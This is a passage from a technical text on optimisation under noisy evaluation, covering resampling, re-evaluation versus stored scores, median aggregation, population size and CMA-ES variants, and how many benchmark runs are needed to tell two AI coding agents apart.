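Noise that simply adds a random error with mean zero cannot put the averages in the wrong order, so the only question is whether the extra accuracy is worth its cost. Liu, Fairbank and colleagues (2016), in *Optimal resampling for the noisy OneMax problem*, answered it for OneMax with normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1. Their algorithm differs slightly from the (1+1) algorithm in that it flips exactly one bit per generation. Parent and offspring therefore always differ by one point. If the algorithm tests each of them r times, it makes the right choice with probability

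½ + ½ erf(√r/2)

where erf is the error function, a standard function for calculating normal probabilities. For a string of ten bits that starts as all zeros, the results are as follows.

| Tests of each string per comparison | Right choices | Evaluations to find the best string |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 206 |
| 2 | 84% | 239 |
| 3 | 89% | 276 |
| 5 | 94% | 362 |
| 10 | 99% | 612 |

Ten tests make nearly every choice correct, but they triple the total number of tests the search needs. Ten bits have only 1,024 possible strings, so even a search that often chooses wrongly soon finds the best one. Liu and colleagues confirmed the calculated totals of tests with 10,000 simulated searches for each setting.

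Under noise, a longer string is much less likely to be all ones. As ones accumulate, a random flip is more likely to hit a one and do damage. If the algorithm chooses correctly 76% of the time, progress and damage balance when 76% of the bits are ones. In the long run, each bit would be a one 76% of the time. Ten bits would then all be ones in 0.76¹⁰, or about 6%, of generations, and a hundred bits in roughly one generation in a trillion. With ten tests per comparison, a hundred bits would all be ones in 28% of generations.

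This is why Liu and colleagues found that the best number of tests increases with the length of the string. It may also help explain why another team, which had tried only ten-bit strings, reported earlier that repeats did not help on noisy OneMax.

Their algorithm can also keep a running average of all the parent's tests. A parent that has survived many comparisons then has a precise score without extra tests. On long strings, this reduced the number of evaluations considerably. Averaging did not fully replace repeated tests, because the offspring's score remained noisy. On 1,000-bit strings with five or fewer tests per comparison, some searches had not found the best string after 10 million evaluations.

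### Keeping the first score

All of these algorithms test the parent again whenever they compare it with an offspring. The usual reason is that a single lucky score could otherwise block the search for a long time. On LeadingOnes, however, retesting the parent harms performance.

Sudholt calculated how much noise the (1+1) algorithm can tolerate if it re-evaluates the parent in every generation. For noise rates q up to one half, the running time is of order n² multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with qn², but the exponent stops growing once it reaches order n. A noise-free search takes about n² generations, so qn² is roughly the number of misreadings in a search of that length. If q is of order (log n)/n², the factor is a power of n and the running time remains polynomial. If q is of higher order, the running time grows faster than any power of n.

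So few misreadings do so much damage because LeadingOnes counts only the ones before the first zero. Suppose the parent has 80 leading ones. A mutation flips bit 30, and in the same generation the evaluator misreads one of the parent's first 20 bits. The parent now appears worse than the damaged offspring, which replaces it. Repairing bit 30 immediately would recover all 80 leading ones. Until that happens, bits 31 to 80 have no effect on the score, and mutations gradually scramble them. By the time the algorithm repairs bit 30, it may have to rebuild most of the ones after it.

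Antipov and Doerr (2025), in *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It*, analysed the same algorithm without the precaution. It scores each string once, when it creates it, and stores that score for as long as the string remains the parent. This is what a programmer would write who did not know that the scores were noisy. With one-bit noise and mutations that flip exactly one bit, they prove that the algorithm finds the best string and scores it correctly within an expected

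(1 + q)n²/(1 − q)² + 3q/(2(1 − q))

generations. The second term is negligible on long strings. At a noise rate of 10% the bound is about 1.4n², and at 50% it is 6n². The tolerable noise rate no longer shrinks as the string gets longer.

The proof follows the parent's stored score, which is always in one of three states.

- **Right.** The stored score equals the true one.
- **Too high.** The evaluator misread a zero as a one. For example, the algorithm stores a score of 4 for 11010 because the evaluator misread the third bit.
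- **Too low.** The evaluator misread a one as a zero. For example, the parent 11010 produces 11110, whose true score is 4, but a misreading of the fourth bit gives it a score of 3. That still beats the parent's 2, so the algorithm accepts the new string and stores 3.

From the right state, the chance of moving to a score that is too high is at most q/n per generation, because the evaluator has to misread one particular bit. The chance of moving to a score that is too low is also at most q/n, because a mutation has to improve the string, which happens with probability 1/n, and the evaluator has to misread the result.

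Returning to a correct stored score is about equally slow. If the stored score is too high, the algorithm can correct it by flipping the misread 0 to a 1. In the example, this produces 11110, whose true score of 4 equals the stored score, and the offspring replaces the parent on a tie. This requires one particular flip and a correct reading, so its probability is (1 − q)/n. If the stored score is too low, the probability of returning is at least as high, because at least one flip gives a string that is good enough. In either case, the stored score therefore stays wrong for at most n/(1 − q) generations on average.

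Antipov and Doerr call the time from one generation in the right state to the next a phase. Its expected length is at most

1 + (q/n + q/n) × n/(1 − q) = (1 + q)/(1 − q)

Detours don't make the average phase length grow with n, because each takes about n generations but the algorithm goes on one only about once in n generations. At a noise rate of 50%, a phase lasts at most three generations on average. A phase raises the score if its first mutation flips the first zero and the evaluator reads the result correctly. This happens with probability (1 − q)/n, so the algorithm needs at most n/(1 − q) phases on average to gain a point, and it needs to gain at most n points. Multiplying the number of phases per point by the number of points and the average phase length gives the main term of the bound.

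Antipov and Doerr describe this as the first such analysis for a single-objective problem, but Qian, Yu and Zhou (2013) had already proved a similar result for OneMax in *Analyzing Evolutionary Optimization in Noisy Environments*. They showed that re-evaluating the parent makes the running time more than polynomial once the one-bit noise rate exceeds the order of (log n)/n, whereas an algorithm that keeps the first score tolerates rates close to 1.

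### How large the difference is in practice

Antipov and Doerr also ran both versions on strings of 8 to 512 bits, with 128 searches per setting and a limit of 100n² generations. They used bitwise noise, which can make the evaluator misread any number of bits in one test. The results for 512 bits were as follows.

| Share of tests with a misreading | Parent tested again every generation | First score kept |
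|---|---|---|
| 1 in 262,000 | always finds the best string | always finds the best string |
| 1 in 42,000 | always finds it, but more slowly | always finds it |
| 1 in 512 | never finds it; best score averages 59% of the maximum | always finds it, as fast as without noise |
| 63% | never finds it; best score averages under 10% of the maximum | always finds it, but more slowly |

A rate of one misreading in 512 tests was enough to make re-evaluation fail, even with a limit of 26 million generations. The comparison counted generations rather than tests, which favoured re-evaluation because it uses two tests per generation instead of one.

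Across all settings, only one search that kept the first score failed to succeed within the limit. It ran on 256 bits at the highest noise level. The evaluator had misread three zeros in one evaluation, and the algorithm had to correct all three in a single step to match the stored score. Without the limit, that search succeeded after about 9.1 million generations.

### Testing the argument against re-evaluation

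Antipov and Doerr expect their finding to hold beyond LeadingOnes. Whether it does depends on several premises, which are not equally general.

Without re-evaluation, recovering from a lucky score depends partly on whether the search can produce a candidate whose true score is at least as high. Under one-bit noise it always can, because a misread score is the true score of a string one flip away. With normally distributed errors, there may be no such candidate. Suppose the OneMax string 11110 has a true score of 4 and gets an error of +4, so the algorithm stores 8. No five-bit string has a true score above 5. Even the perfect string can then replace the parent only if its own test has an error of at least +3, which happens about once in 740 tests if the standard deviation is 1. The stored score never falls, and any test that beats it raises it further, making the next replacement harder.

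Mutation must also correct errors faster than noise creates new ones. With bitwise noise, the evaluator misreads j particular zeros with probability (q/n)^j, where q is now the average number of misread bits per test. Correcting all j at once takes time of order n^j, so errors that take longer to correct are correspondingly rarer. The proof for this case requires the noise to flip fewer bits on average than mutation does, and it covers values of q up to about 0.39. The experiments at the highest noise level, where both flip one bit on average, suggest that the true limit is higher. Some limit of this kind must exist, because if the evaluator were as likely to misread ten zeros as one, the algorithm would often have to wait for a mutation that corrects ten bits at once.

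Retesting a parent can harm the search because it creates errors that a stored score avoids. A parent may go through thousands of comparisons, and each new test is another chance for it to look worse than it is. Close to the best string, nearly every mutation is harmful, so the offspring that could replace the parent is usually worse. This problem extends well beyond LeadingOnes, but it applies most strongly when the parent gets only one fresh test at a time. Averaging several tests or keeping a running average, as Liu and colleagues' algorithm did, would make such errors less common, but the experiments did not include an algorithm that does either.

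Antipov and Doerr add two practical objections. Re-evaluation requires more tests, and users must know beforehand that their scores are noisy, since they would otherwise have no reason to test the same candidate twice. Both are true, but doubling the number of tests matters little if the search would otherwise never end.

### Where keeping old scores fails

Route-finding is an example. Ant colony optimisation is a search method modelled on how ants mark their trails. Simulated ants travel through a network of roads, choosing each road at random but favouring those with strong markings. The algorithm then strengthens the markings along the best route found so far, so later ants are more likely to follow it.

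Dirk Sudholt and Christian Thyssen analysed an ant colony algorithm for finding the shortest path when random delays lengthen travel times. The algorithm stores the best route with its recorded time and never tests that route again. According to Sudholt, the noise can make the ants "risk-seeking", so they settle on a worse route and take exponential time to find the right one.

Suppose one route always takes 10 minutes, and another takes 8 minutes plus a random delay that averages 4. The second route is slower on average, at 12 minutes, but eventually an ant will complete it in 8.5 minutes, a record the first route can never match. With the misread bit string, the search could still find a string whose true score equaled the mistaken one, but neither route here averages 8.5 minutes. Programs that evolve AI agents and keep each design's first score run the same risk of favoring a design that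 is worse on average.

Testing the stored route again removes the obstacle. If the delay follows an exponential distribution, the reliable route wins 61% of fresh comparisons. Dinot, Doerr and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Analyses of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms in the Presence of Noise*, report that retesting the best route at every comparison lets the ant algorithm efficiently solve many problems that the original could not. Benjamin Doerr, Ashish Ranjan Hota and Timo Kötzing proved this, and Doerr later co-wrote the case against re-evaluation.

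*Theory of Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms* (2018) reports that the version that keeps old scores succeeds despite noise if the noise has the same distribution on every road. Noise can mislead it when some roads are more variable than others, because keeping the best score favours the most variable option. Engineers comparing a steady robot gait with an erratic one should therefore be wary of judging them by the best time each has ever achieved.

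### Median or mean

Doerr and Sutton (2019), in *When resampling to cope with noise, use median, not mean*, recommend combining repeated tests of a candidate by taking the median. They prove that for a broad class of noise, in which readings concentrate around the true score, the median of order log n tests is very likely to equal that score. Using the median therefore increases the algorithm's running time by only a logarithmic factor over the noise-free case. They also show that in two standard situations, averaging cannot achieve a polynomial running time, even with more tests.

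The median works because it depends on how many readings are wrong, not on how wrong they are. Suppose the evaluator misreads 20% of tests. With 15 tests, the median can differ from the true score only if at least eight are misreadings, which happens 0.4% of the time. This also limits what we can conclude from the LeadingOnes experiments, because at any one-bit noise rate clearly below one half, an algorithm could retest the parent in every generation and avoid nearly all the damage by taking the median of enough tests. Keeping the first score would still take fewer tests.

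The median can also fail, because it may be unrelated to the true score when fewer than half of the evaluations return that score. In Qian and colleagues' third construction, once fewer than 0.5% of the bits are zeros, four evaluations in five return large negative numbers unrelated to the string. The median then fails to rank the strings correctly, although the mean still does.

Skewed errors cause a different problem, because they make the median differ from the mean. A delivery company that pays its drivers by the minute needs the route with the lowest average time, and the median ignores the rare two-hour delays that raise that average. The median also discards most of the information in tests with only two outcomes. If success scores 1 and failure scores 0, an agent that solves a task 60% of the time and one that solves it 90% of the time both have a median score of 1.

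## Larger populations and smaller steps as alternatives to repeats

A search can average out noise over many candidates tested once each, instead of testing each candidate repeatedly. This is called implicit averaging. Evolution strategies do this by moving to the mean of their best offspring. Moving only part of the way to that mean has much the same effect as a larger population.

### How a mean cancels errors

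Suppose the walking robot's gait has ten settings. An evolution strategy keeps a current best guess for all ten, called the centre, and repeats four steps.

1. It draws 40 gaits at random around the centre.
2. It times each gait once.
3. It selects the ten fastest.
4. It averages the settings of those ten, and the average becomes the new centre.

Some of the ten gaits were selected only because of a lucky timing. These gaits are as likely to have a given setting too high as too low, so the errors largely cancel in the average.

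To see how well they cancel, suppose that near the centre speed rises steadily with stride length and doesn't depend on the other settings. The strategy varies each setting with a standard deviation of one unit. Let v be the standard deviation of the timing error divided by that of the gaits' true speeds. If the strategy times each gait m times and keeps the best μ, the centre moves towards longer strides by an average of

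c/√(1 + v²/m)

units, where c is the average of the top μ values when one draws as many standard normal numbers as there are gaits. In each of the other settings the centre moves at random, with a standard deviation of 1/√μ. For v = 2 and 40 tests per generation, the moves are as follows.

| Gaits × tests of each | Gaits kept | Useful move | Random move in each other setting | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
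| 40 × 1 | 10 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 1.8 |
| 20 × 2 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 1.6 |
| 8 × 5 | 2 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 1.2 |
| 4 × 10 | 1 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.9 |

Repeats lengthen the random moves more than they lengthen the useful one. Apart from small changes in c, the ratio of the useful move to the random ones is proportional to 1/√(m + v²). The same sum, m + v², determines the error of a group average at a fixed budget, so the argument for testing new candidates, which began with Fitzpatrick and Grefenstette, also applies to this kind of search. If the noise is so strong that v² is much larger than m, repeats and new gaits are about equally good at pointing the centre in the right direction.

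### How close a noisy search can get

Dirk Arnold and Hans-Georg Beyer analysed evolution strategies on a noisy sphere function, whose true value f is the squared distance to the best point. Lower values are therefore better. Let d be the number of settings, s the standard deviation of the mutations and σ that of the noise. When d is large, the centre's random movement adds about ds²/μ to the squared distance in each generation. Its useful movement subtracts about

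2√f·s·c/√(1 + v²), with v = σ/(2√f·s)

Long steps make the random part too large, while short steps make the offspring so similar that noise hides their differences. For very short steps, the useful part approaches 4fs²c/σ, which exceeds the random part only if f is greater than dσ/(4cμ). Below that value, the centre moves away from the best point on average, whatever the step size.

The same calculation covers repeats and partial moves. If the strategy tests each offspring m times and moves the centre only a fraction η of the way to the new mean, the limit becomes

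smallest f ≈ ηdσ/(4cμ√m)

The fraction η is the learning rate. With ten settings, noise of standard deviation 1 and ten survivors out of 40, the limit is 0.20. Testing each offspring four times lowers it to 0.10. Using four times as many offspring and survivors lowers it to 0.05, and so does moving only a quarter of the way each time (η = 1/4). Smaller steps need no extra tests per generation, but the search takes more generations to cover the same distance.

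This also helps to explain why Beyer's earlier work favoured repeats over more offspring. That work concerned strategies with a single parent, where μ stays at 1 and extra offspring can help only by raising c. Going from 10 offspring to 100 raises c from 1.54 to 2.51 and lowers the limit by 39%, whereas testing each of the original 10 ten times lowers it by 68%.

### How large a population bit strings need

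Bit strings cannot be averaged, but a larger population can still make the search robust to noise. Antipov, Doerr and Ivanova showed this in *Already Moderate Population Sizes Provably Yield Strong Robustness to Noise* (2024) for an algorithm that creates λ offspring from one parent and compares the best of them with the parent. On OneMax with bitwise noise and strings of length n, the algorithm can tolerate a constant share of misread tests as n grows, provided that λ ≥ C ln n for some unspecified constant C. With a single offspring, the tolerable share shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n. When λ is of order log n, the running time remains of order n log n, as it is without noise.

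The proof relies on an apparent improvement being either real or harmless. If an offspring seems to have gained a one, either mutation flipped that bit or the evaluator misread it. If mutation flips one bit on average and the evaluator misreads q, the gain is real with probability of about 1/(1 + q). Otherwise the bit still has the parent's value, and accepting the offspring does no harm. The evaluator can hide damage only by misreading the same bit that mutation spoiled, which is rare. With enough offspring, at least one is almost certainly an undamaged copy of the parent with a correct score, so an offspring that looks worse than the parent is almost never selected.

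Earlier results by Christian Gießen and Timo Kötzing, which Antipov and colleagues summarise, required much larger populations. Gießen and Kötzing proved that (n log n)/q offspring or (log n)/q parents are enough for one-bit noise at rate q. Both sizes grow as the noise gets weaker, but the proofs show only that these sizes are sufficient, not that weaker noise requires a larger population.

In *The Benefit of Sex in Noisy Evolutionary Search* (2015), Friedrich, Kötzing and colleagues studied the compact genetic algorithm under normally distributed noise. Instead of storing a population of bit strings, the algorithm stores the probability of a one at each position, starting at one half. In each step, it draws two strings from these probabilities, tests each once, and shifts the probabilities by 1/K towards the winner wherever the two strings differ. K is the size of the population that the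 probabilities represent. With K = 10,000, a wrong comparison shifts a probability by only 0.0001, and later comparisons can reverse it. If K is too small, a run of bad luck can push a probability to zero, and the algorithm never tries a one in that position again.

The following table gives the population sizes that suffice on OneMax, with the order of the number of tests.

| Algorithm | Noise | Sufficient size | Tests needed |
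|---|---|---|---|
| One parent, λ offspring | bitwise, constant rate | λ = C ln n | n log n |
| One parent, λ offspring | one-bit, rate q | λ of order (n log n)/q | n²λ/q |
| μ parents, one offspring | one-bit, rate q | μ of order (log n)/q | μn log n |
| Compact genetic algorithm | normal, variance σ² | K growing faster than σ²√n log n | Kσ²√n log(Kn) |

When K is close to its smallest permitted size, the last bound grows roughly as σ⁴, so doubling the standard deviation multiplies it by 16, though the growth is still polynomial. Friedrich and colleagues prove that the algorithm with μ parents and no recombination fails once σ² reaches n³, whatever fixed power of n is chosen for μ. For 100 bits, that threshold is a standard deviation of 1,000, ten times the range of true scores.

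They also found that, on 100 bits, the compact genetic algorithm needed about a tenth as many tests as a hill-climber that tests each string a number of times proportional to σ² log n. Both programs were given the noise variance. If the variance is unknown, a program can start with a low guess and double it after each failed search, provided it can detect success. Experiments in *From Understanding Genetic Drift to a Smart-Restart Mechanism for Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms* (2022) suggest that the polynomial scaling also holds on functions other than OneMax.

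### When small populations collapse

A larger population slows the search if there is no noise to protect against. *Runtime Analysis of the (μ+1)-ES in a Homogenous Progress Model* (Lengler and Ravi, 2026) measured this slowdown for a search still far from the optimum. The algorithm holds μ candidates. At each step it mutates a random one, tests the offspring once and drops the candidate with the lowest score. It never retests a candidate. A mutation changes true fitness by a normally distributed amount with mean −δ and standard deviation 1, so most offspring are worse than their parents.

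Without noise, a population of μ candidates provably makes roughly (log μ)/μ times as much progress per test as a single parent, for μ up to e^δ. In simulations, this ratio closely followed (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/μ)/μ, which is about 5% for 100 candidates.

For noisy scores, Lengler and Ravi have simulations but no proof. With δ = 5 and noise of standard deviation 2, progress in small populations fell several orders of magnitude below the noise-free rate, while large populations lost far less. The best population size was then greater than one and increased with the noise. They leave open whether the advantage of larger populations lasts or is only temporary.

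The collapse probably happens because lucky scores are stored. If a single parent's score is correct, an offspring replaces it only when the change in fitness plus the test error is positive, and this sum averages −5. The error supplies four-fifths of the sum's variance, so the first offspring to succeed is, on average, 3.8 units worse than its parent, with an average error of +4.6. Every later offspring has to beat that inflated score. In a larger population, an offspring has to beat only the worst stored score, which takes less luck.

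### Three ways to adapt CMA-ES

Few users know the noise level well enough to set a population size from a formula. The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, or CMA-ES, is a standard method for problems with continuous settings, and several of its variants adjust to noise automatically. CMA-ES moves its centre to a weighted mean of the best offspring and uses them to adjust how widely and in which directions to spread the next generation. By default it creates 4 + 3 ln d offspring, rounded down, where d is the number of settings, so ten settings give ten offspring.

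PSA-CMA-ES adapts the population size. It adds offspring when its recent moves look imprecise and removes them when the moves are precise enough.

LRA-CMA-ES adapts the learning rate instead. *CMA-ES with Learning Rate Adaptation* (Nomura, Akimoto and Ono, 2024) shows that the random part of the search path depends on the learning rate divided by the population size, so halving the learning rate has much the same effect as doubling the population. The method estimates how much of the recent movement is systematic and how much is random, and sets the learning rate in proportion to the ratio of systematic to random movement. At a learning rate of 1/10, ten generations together make about one full move, in which the systematic parts add up and the random parts partly cancel.

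UH-CMA-ES adapts the number of repeats. It tests some of the offspring again and increases the number of tests per candidate if their ranks change too much. AR-CMA-ES, by Dinu, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *An Adaptive Re-evaluation Method for Evolution Strategy under Additive Noise*, calculates the number from estimates of the noise and of the function's slope and curvature. The expected gain from one generation is at least G − H/m, where G is the bound without noise and H is proportional to the noise variance. Dividing by m gives the gain per test, G/m − H/m², which is largest at

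m = 2H/G

At that point noise takes away half of G. Near the optimum G shrinks, so the number of repeats rises.

Dinu and colleagues compared these variants at equal budgets on ten artificial functions and three noise levels, running 20 searches for each combination. They also included a fixed schedule of three stages, each with ten times as many repeats as the one before. All methods started with 100 offspring. On functions of 20 settings, the following shares of searches came within a given distance of the true minimum value.

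| Method | What changes | Within 4 × 10⁻⁵ after 10⁷ tests | Within 4 × 10⁻⁷ after 10⁹ tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR-CMA-ES | repeats, by formula | 27% | 19% |
| UH-CMA-ES | repeats, by rank changes | 9% | 10% |
| Three-stage | repeats, by schedule | 12% | 0% |
| LRA-CMA-ES | learning rate | 14% | 0% |
| PSA-CMA-ES | population size | 0% | 0% |

The ranking depends on the accuracy required. With 10⁹ tests, UH-CMA-ES did as well as AR-CMA-ES at accuracies of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵. The noise was also exactly the kind AR-CMA-ES assumes. On one non-smooth function, AR-CMA-ES estimated the curvature wrongly and its error was about a hundred times that of ordinary CMA-ES. It also weights offspring by score differences instead of ranks, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of this from that of the repeats. The results therefore don't prove that repeats are generally better than smaller steps.

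Nomura and colleagues compared the learning-rate and population variants with and without noise. On noisy functions of ten settings, with up to 10⁸ tests per search, adapting the learning rate usually did better. On noise-free functions of 10 to 40 settings, with up to 10⁷ tests, adapting the population usually did better. They caution that different tuning could narrow these gaps.

The accuracies in the table are finer than direct measurement allows. At the lowest noise level, with a standard deviation of 1, running all 10⁷ tests at a single point would estimate its value with a standard error of 0.0003, about eight times the threshold of 4 × 10⁻⁵. The search can do better because it tests points further from the centre, where the differences are larger, and uses the results to estimate where the centre is.

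### Noise that fades near the optimum

How many repeats a search needs as it nears the optimum depends on whether the noise shrinks too. In *Noisy Optimization* (2014), Cauwet assumes that the noise variance is at most f^z, where f is the distance from the best possible score and z is a constant. Near the optimum, the differences between offspring are typically about the size of f. The noise relative to these differences is then at most of order f^(z/2 − 1), which shrinks as the search improves if z is greater than 2.

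Cauwet proves that a fixed number of repeats can be enough in that case. An evolution strategy that converges quickly without noise will very probably rank the candidates in every generation correctly if each one gets a large enough fixed number of tests. Each further digit of accuracy then takes about the same number of tests as the one before. If z is exactly 2, the noise stays in proportion to the differences, and a fixed number of tests is not enough when the errors have no upper bound.

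The next table shows how many tests of each candidate bring the standard error down to f itself.

| Noise | f = 0.1 | f = 0.01 | f = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant standard deviation of 1 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Pass or fail, where f is the failure rate | 9 | 99 | 999 |
| Standard deviation equal to f | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Cauwet gives the success rate of a control program as an example of fading noise. This pass-or-fail noise fades too slowly for the theorem to apply, because its variance is f(1 − f), which corresponds to a z of about 1. A search among programs that rarely fail therefore still needs more and more tests as the programs improve.

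An experiment with z = 2.1, 15 settings and 500,000 tests per search shows how hard it is to choose a fixed number of tests per candidate. Over 50 searches, the median result was best with 12 tests, but the mean was best with 20 because a few searches with 16 or fewer moved far from the optimum. Cauwet offers no rule for choosing the number, but suggests statistical races, which keep testing candidates while their order is in doubt.

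Under constant noise, every fixed setting eventually reaches a limit like the one on the sphere, so the number of tests per generation has to keep growing for the search to converge. Cauwet cites a proof by Sandra Astete-Morales, Jialin Liu and Olivier Teytaud that convergence returns if the number of repeats grows exponentially with the generations, or as a power of the inverse step size. Convergence is slower, because the error falls only as a power of the total number of tests. Noise also limits newer methods. *A Direction Adaptation Evolution Strategy for Noisy Derivative-Free Optimization* (Kimiaei and Yousefi, 2026) proves guarantees for bounded noise, but they hold only down to an accuracy that the noise determines.

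### Choosing between the remedies

A large population suits parallel hardware. If a test takes ten minutes, 100 machines can test 100 offspring in that time, while one machine needs almost 17 hours before the centre can move. With one machine, a small population and a low learning rate average out the noise while the search keeps moving. Nomura and colleagues prefer adapting the learning rate even on parallel machines, because the number of offspring can then stay equal to the number of machines. A changing population may leave some machines idle.

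Repeats become more attractive when new candidates take a lot of time or money to produce, as they do when benchmark items take a lot of time or money. Even computing time can matter if the tests take almost no time to run. In the experiments by Dinu and colleagues, 10⁷ tests on 20 settings took AR-CMA-ES 16 to 18 seconds. LRA-CMA-ES took 25 to 53 seconds, probably because it generates and ranks many more candidates.

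If noise is weak compared with the differences between candidates, a small population with each candidate tested once is usually fastest. As the candidates improve, those differences shrink and the same noise matters more. This is a reason to adapt the settings during the search instead of fixing them at the start.

Implicit averaging is most useful when the user can adopt the population's average as the solution. This works for a gait with a single best region, but if both long slow strides and short quick ones work well, their average may be worse than either. Programs and written prompts cannot be averaged, so a search over them has to return one of the candidates it tested, and a large population does not make that candidate's single score more accurate.

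## How many runs it takes to tell two models or agents apart

Comparing two systems takes more trials than scoring one, because both scores contain random error and the variances of the errors add. If each score has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 2.1 points. A gain of 2 points between single runs of two agents may therefore be due to chance.

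### Ten runs of each agent

Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models whose weights anyone can download. Qwen3-32B is a general model, DeepSWE-preview is a version of it trained further in programming, and Devstral-2 is a larger programming model. They ran each model in two scaffolds, the programs that give a model its tools and return the results to it. One was their own minimal scaffold, nano-agent, and the other was R2E-Gym, which DeepSWE-preview's developers had used to train it. They tested each combination at its recommended temperature and at zero. They ran each of these twelve settings ten times on the 500 items of SWE-bench Verified, producing 60,000 trajectories, or complete records of a trial. The table gives each setting's average score, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

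| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% (0.7) | 16.4% (1.2) |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% (1.4) | 22.3% (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% (1.0) | 20.4% (1.0) |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% (1.5) | 19.2% (1.5) |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% (1.1) | 63.8% (1.6) |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% (1.5) | 35.4% (1.7) |

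The best and worst of ten normally distributed scores differ by about 3.1 standard deviations on average, so standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.8 points are consistent with the gaps of 2.2 to 6.0 points between best and worst runs. The standard deviation is the better figure for planning because it would settle near a fixed value if the testers added more runs, while the gap would widen.

Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the variation in any of the six pairs. It lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points in one scaffold and 15 in the other, which supports Miller's warning that a lower temperature can change what is being measured.

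The variation is roughly as large as simple theory predicts. If success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average within-item variance would be 1/6, and a run of 500 items would have a standard deviation of √(1/6 ÷ 500), or 1.8 percentage points. Most observed standard deviations are lower because the agents had fewer items on which they succeeded about half the time than an even spread would give.

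### From one token to a different outcome

In the Django trials described earlier, a different word led the agent to a different command. The output of each command becomes part of the model's input, so the agent can soon have different information in two trials.

Bjarnason and colleagues found that the trials they compared first differed within the first 1% of the trajectory. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median first difference came at token 5 at the recommended temperature and at token 56 at temperature zero, so setting the temperature to zero delayed the split but did not prevent it.

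However, most early differences do not change the result. If an agent's score on 500 items has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points between runs, the average within-item variance is 500 × 0.015², or about 0.11. Two trials of an item with success probability p disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the within-item variance. Two runs of the same agent therefore give opposite results on about 22% of items, or 112 of the 500. They agree on the other 388, although two long trajectories sampled at a normal temperature almost never match.

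### Runs needed for a given gain

Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when one exists. Testers usually aim for 80% power and accept a 5% chance of declaring a difference between two equally good systems.

Suppose each agent gets n runs, each with standard deviation σ, and the true difference is Δ. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). To keep false alarms at 5%, the tester declares a difference only if the observed one exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If Δ were exactly that large, the observed difference would fall short half the time. Raising the success rate to 80% requires Δ to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Solving Δ = (1.96 + 0.84)σ√(2/n) for n gives

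n = 2 × (2.80 × σ/Δ)² ≈ 15.7 × (σ/Δ)²

Bjarnason and colleagues applied this formula to the lowest, median and highest deviations they observed and got the following numbers of runs per agent.

| True gain | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

At the median deviation, detecting a 2-point gain takes nine runs of 500 items per agent, or 4,500 trials. Detecting a 1-point gain takes four times as many, or 36 runs and 18,000 trials per agent. *The Resolution Hypothesis*, which concerns methods for evolving agents, estimates that detecting a 1.2-point gap takes 33 to 181 runs per method, depending on the benchmark.

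These numbers are approximate because the formula treats σ as known, but ten runs estimate it poorly. An observed standard deviation of 1.5 points is compatible with a true value anywhere from 1.0 to 2.7, and over that range the number of runs needed to detect a 2-point gain rises from 5 to 30. A tester who estimates σ from the same runs used for the comparison also needs about one extra run per agent.

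Picking the better agent takes fewer runs than proving it is better. If σ is 1.5 points and the true gap is 2 points, one run of each agent puts them in the right order 83% of the time. But one run of each is not enough to show that the agents really differ, because the scores of two equally good agents would differ by 2 points or more 35% of the time, and by 3 points or more 16% of the time.

### The choice of items

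All of these runs use the same 500 items, so the deviation between them contains no variation from the choice of items.

Qiu (2026) measured how large that variation can be in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*. He took the public results of 129 agents on SWE-bench Verified, each with one recorded trial per item, and repeatedly drew 40 of the 500 items at random. An agent's score typically had a standard deviation of 7.1 points across draws. All of this variation came from which items were drawn, because the recorded outcomes were fixed.

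Items that share a source make the problem worse. The 500 items come from 12 software projects. When Qiu drew the 40 items from only two projects, 20 from each, the deviation rose to 9.0 points, about what 26 items drawn at random would give. The effect was much stronger on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems that a program generates by changing the names and numbers in templates. The deviation was 2.7 points for 100 problems from 100 templates, but 9.2 points for 100 problems from ten templates, with ten versions of each. With only ten templates, standard 95% confidence intervals contained the true score just 51% of the time.

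A textbook formula gives a first estimate of this loss. If each source supplies V problems, the standard deviation grows by a factor of about

√(1 + (V − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the intraclass correlation between problems from the same source. A small pilot put ρ at 0.74 for templates, so ten versions of each should multiply the deviation by 2.8. The measured factor was 3.5. The formula assumes an unlimited supply of templates, but the draw of 100 used a large share of those available, which made that score unusually precise. For software projects ρ was only about 0.04, and Qiu could estimate it from the published results of ten earlier agents without running anything.

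### Comparing two agents on the same items

Testing both agents on the same items removes part of the error that comes from the choice of items. An easy set raises both scores, so the difference between them changes less than either score does. A paired comparison accounts for this by subtracting one agent's result from the other's on each item and calculating the standard error from those differences.

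Suppose agents A and B each attempt 500 items once, with these results.

| | B solves it | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A solves it | 250 | 70 |
| A fails | 50 | 130 |

A scores 64% and B scores 60% on the same 500 items. If the two scores are treated as independent, the 4-point gap has a standard error of √(0.64 × 0.36/500 + 0.60 × 0.40/500), or 3.1 points. In the paired comparison, A's score minus B's is +1 on 70 items, −1 on 50 and 0 on the other 380. The variance of this difference is 120/500 − 0.04², or 0.238, and the standard error of its average is √(0.238/500), or 2.2 points. Pairing raises the gap from 1.3 to 1.8 standard errors, still short of the 1.96 required at the 5% level. McNemar's test, which Mustahsan and colleagues recommend for this purpose, uses only the 120 items on which the agents differ and leads to the same conclusion.

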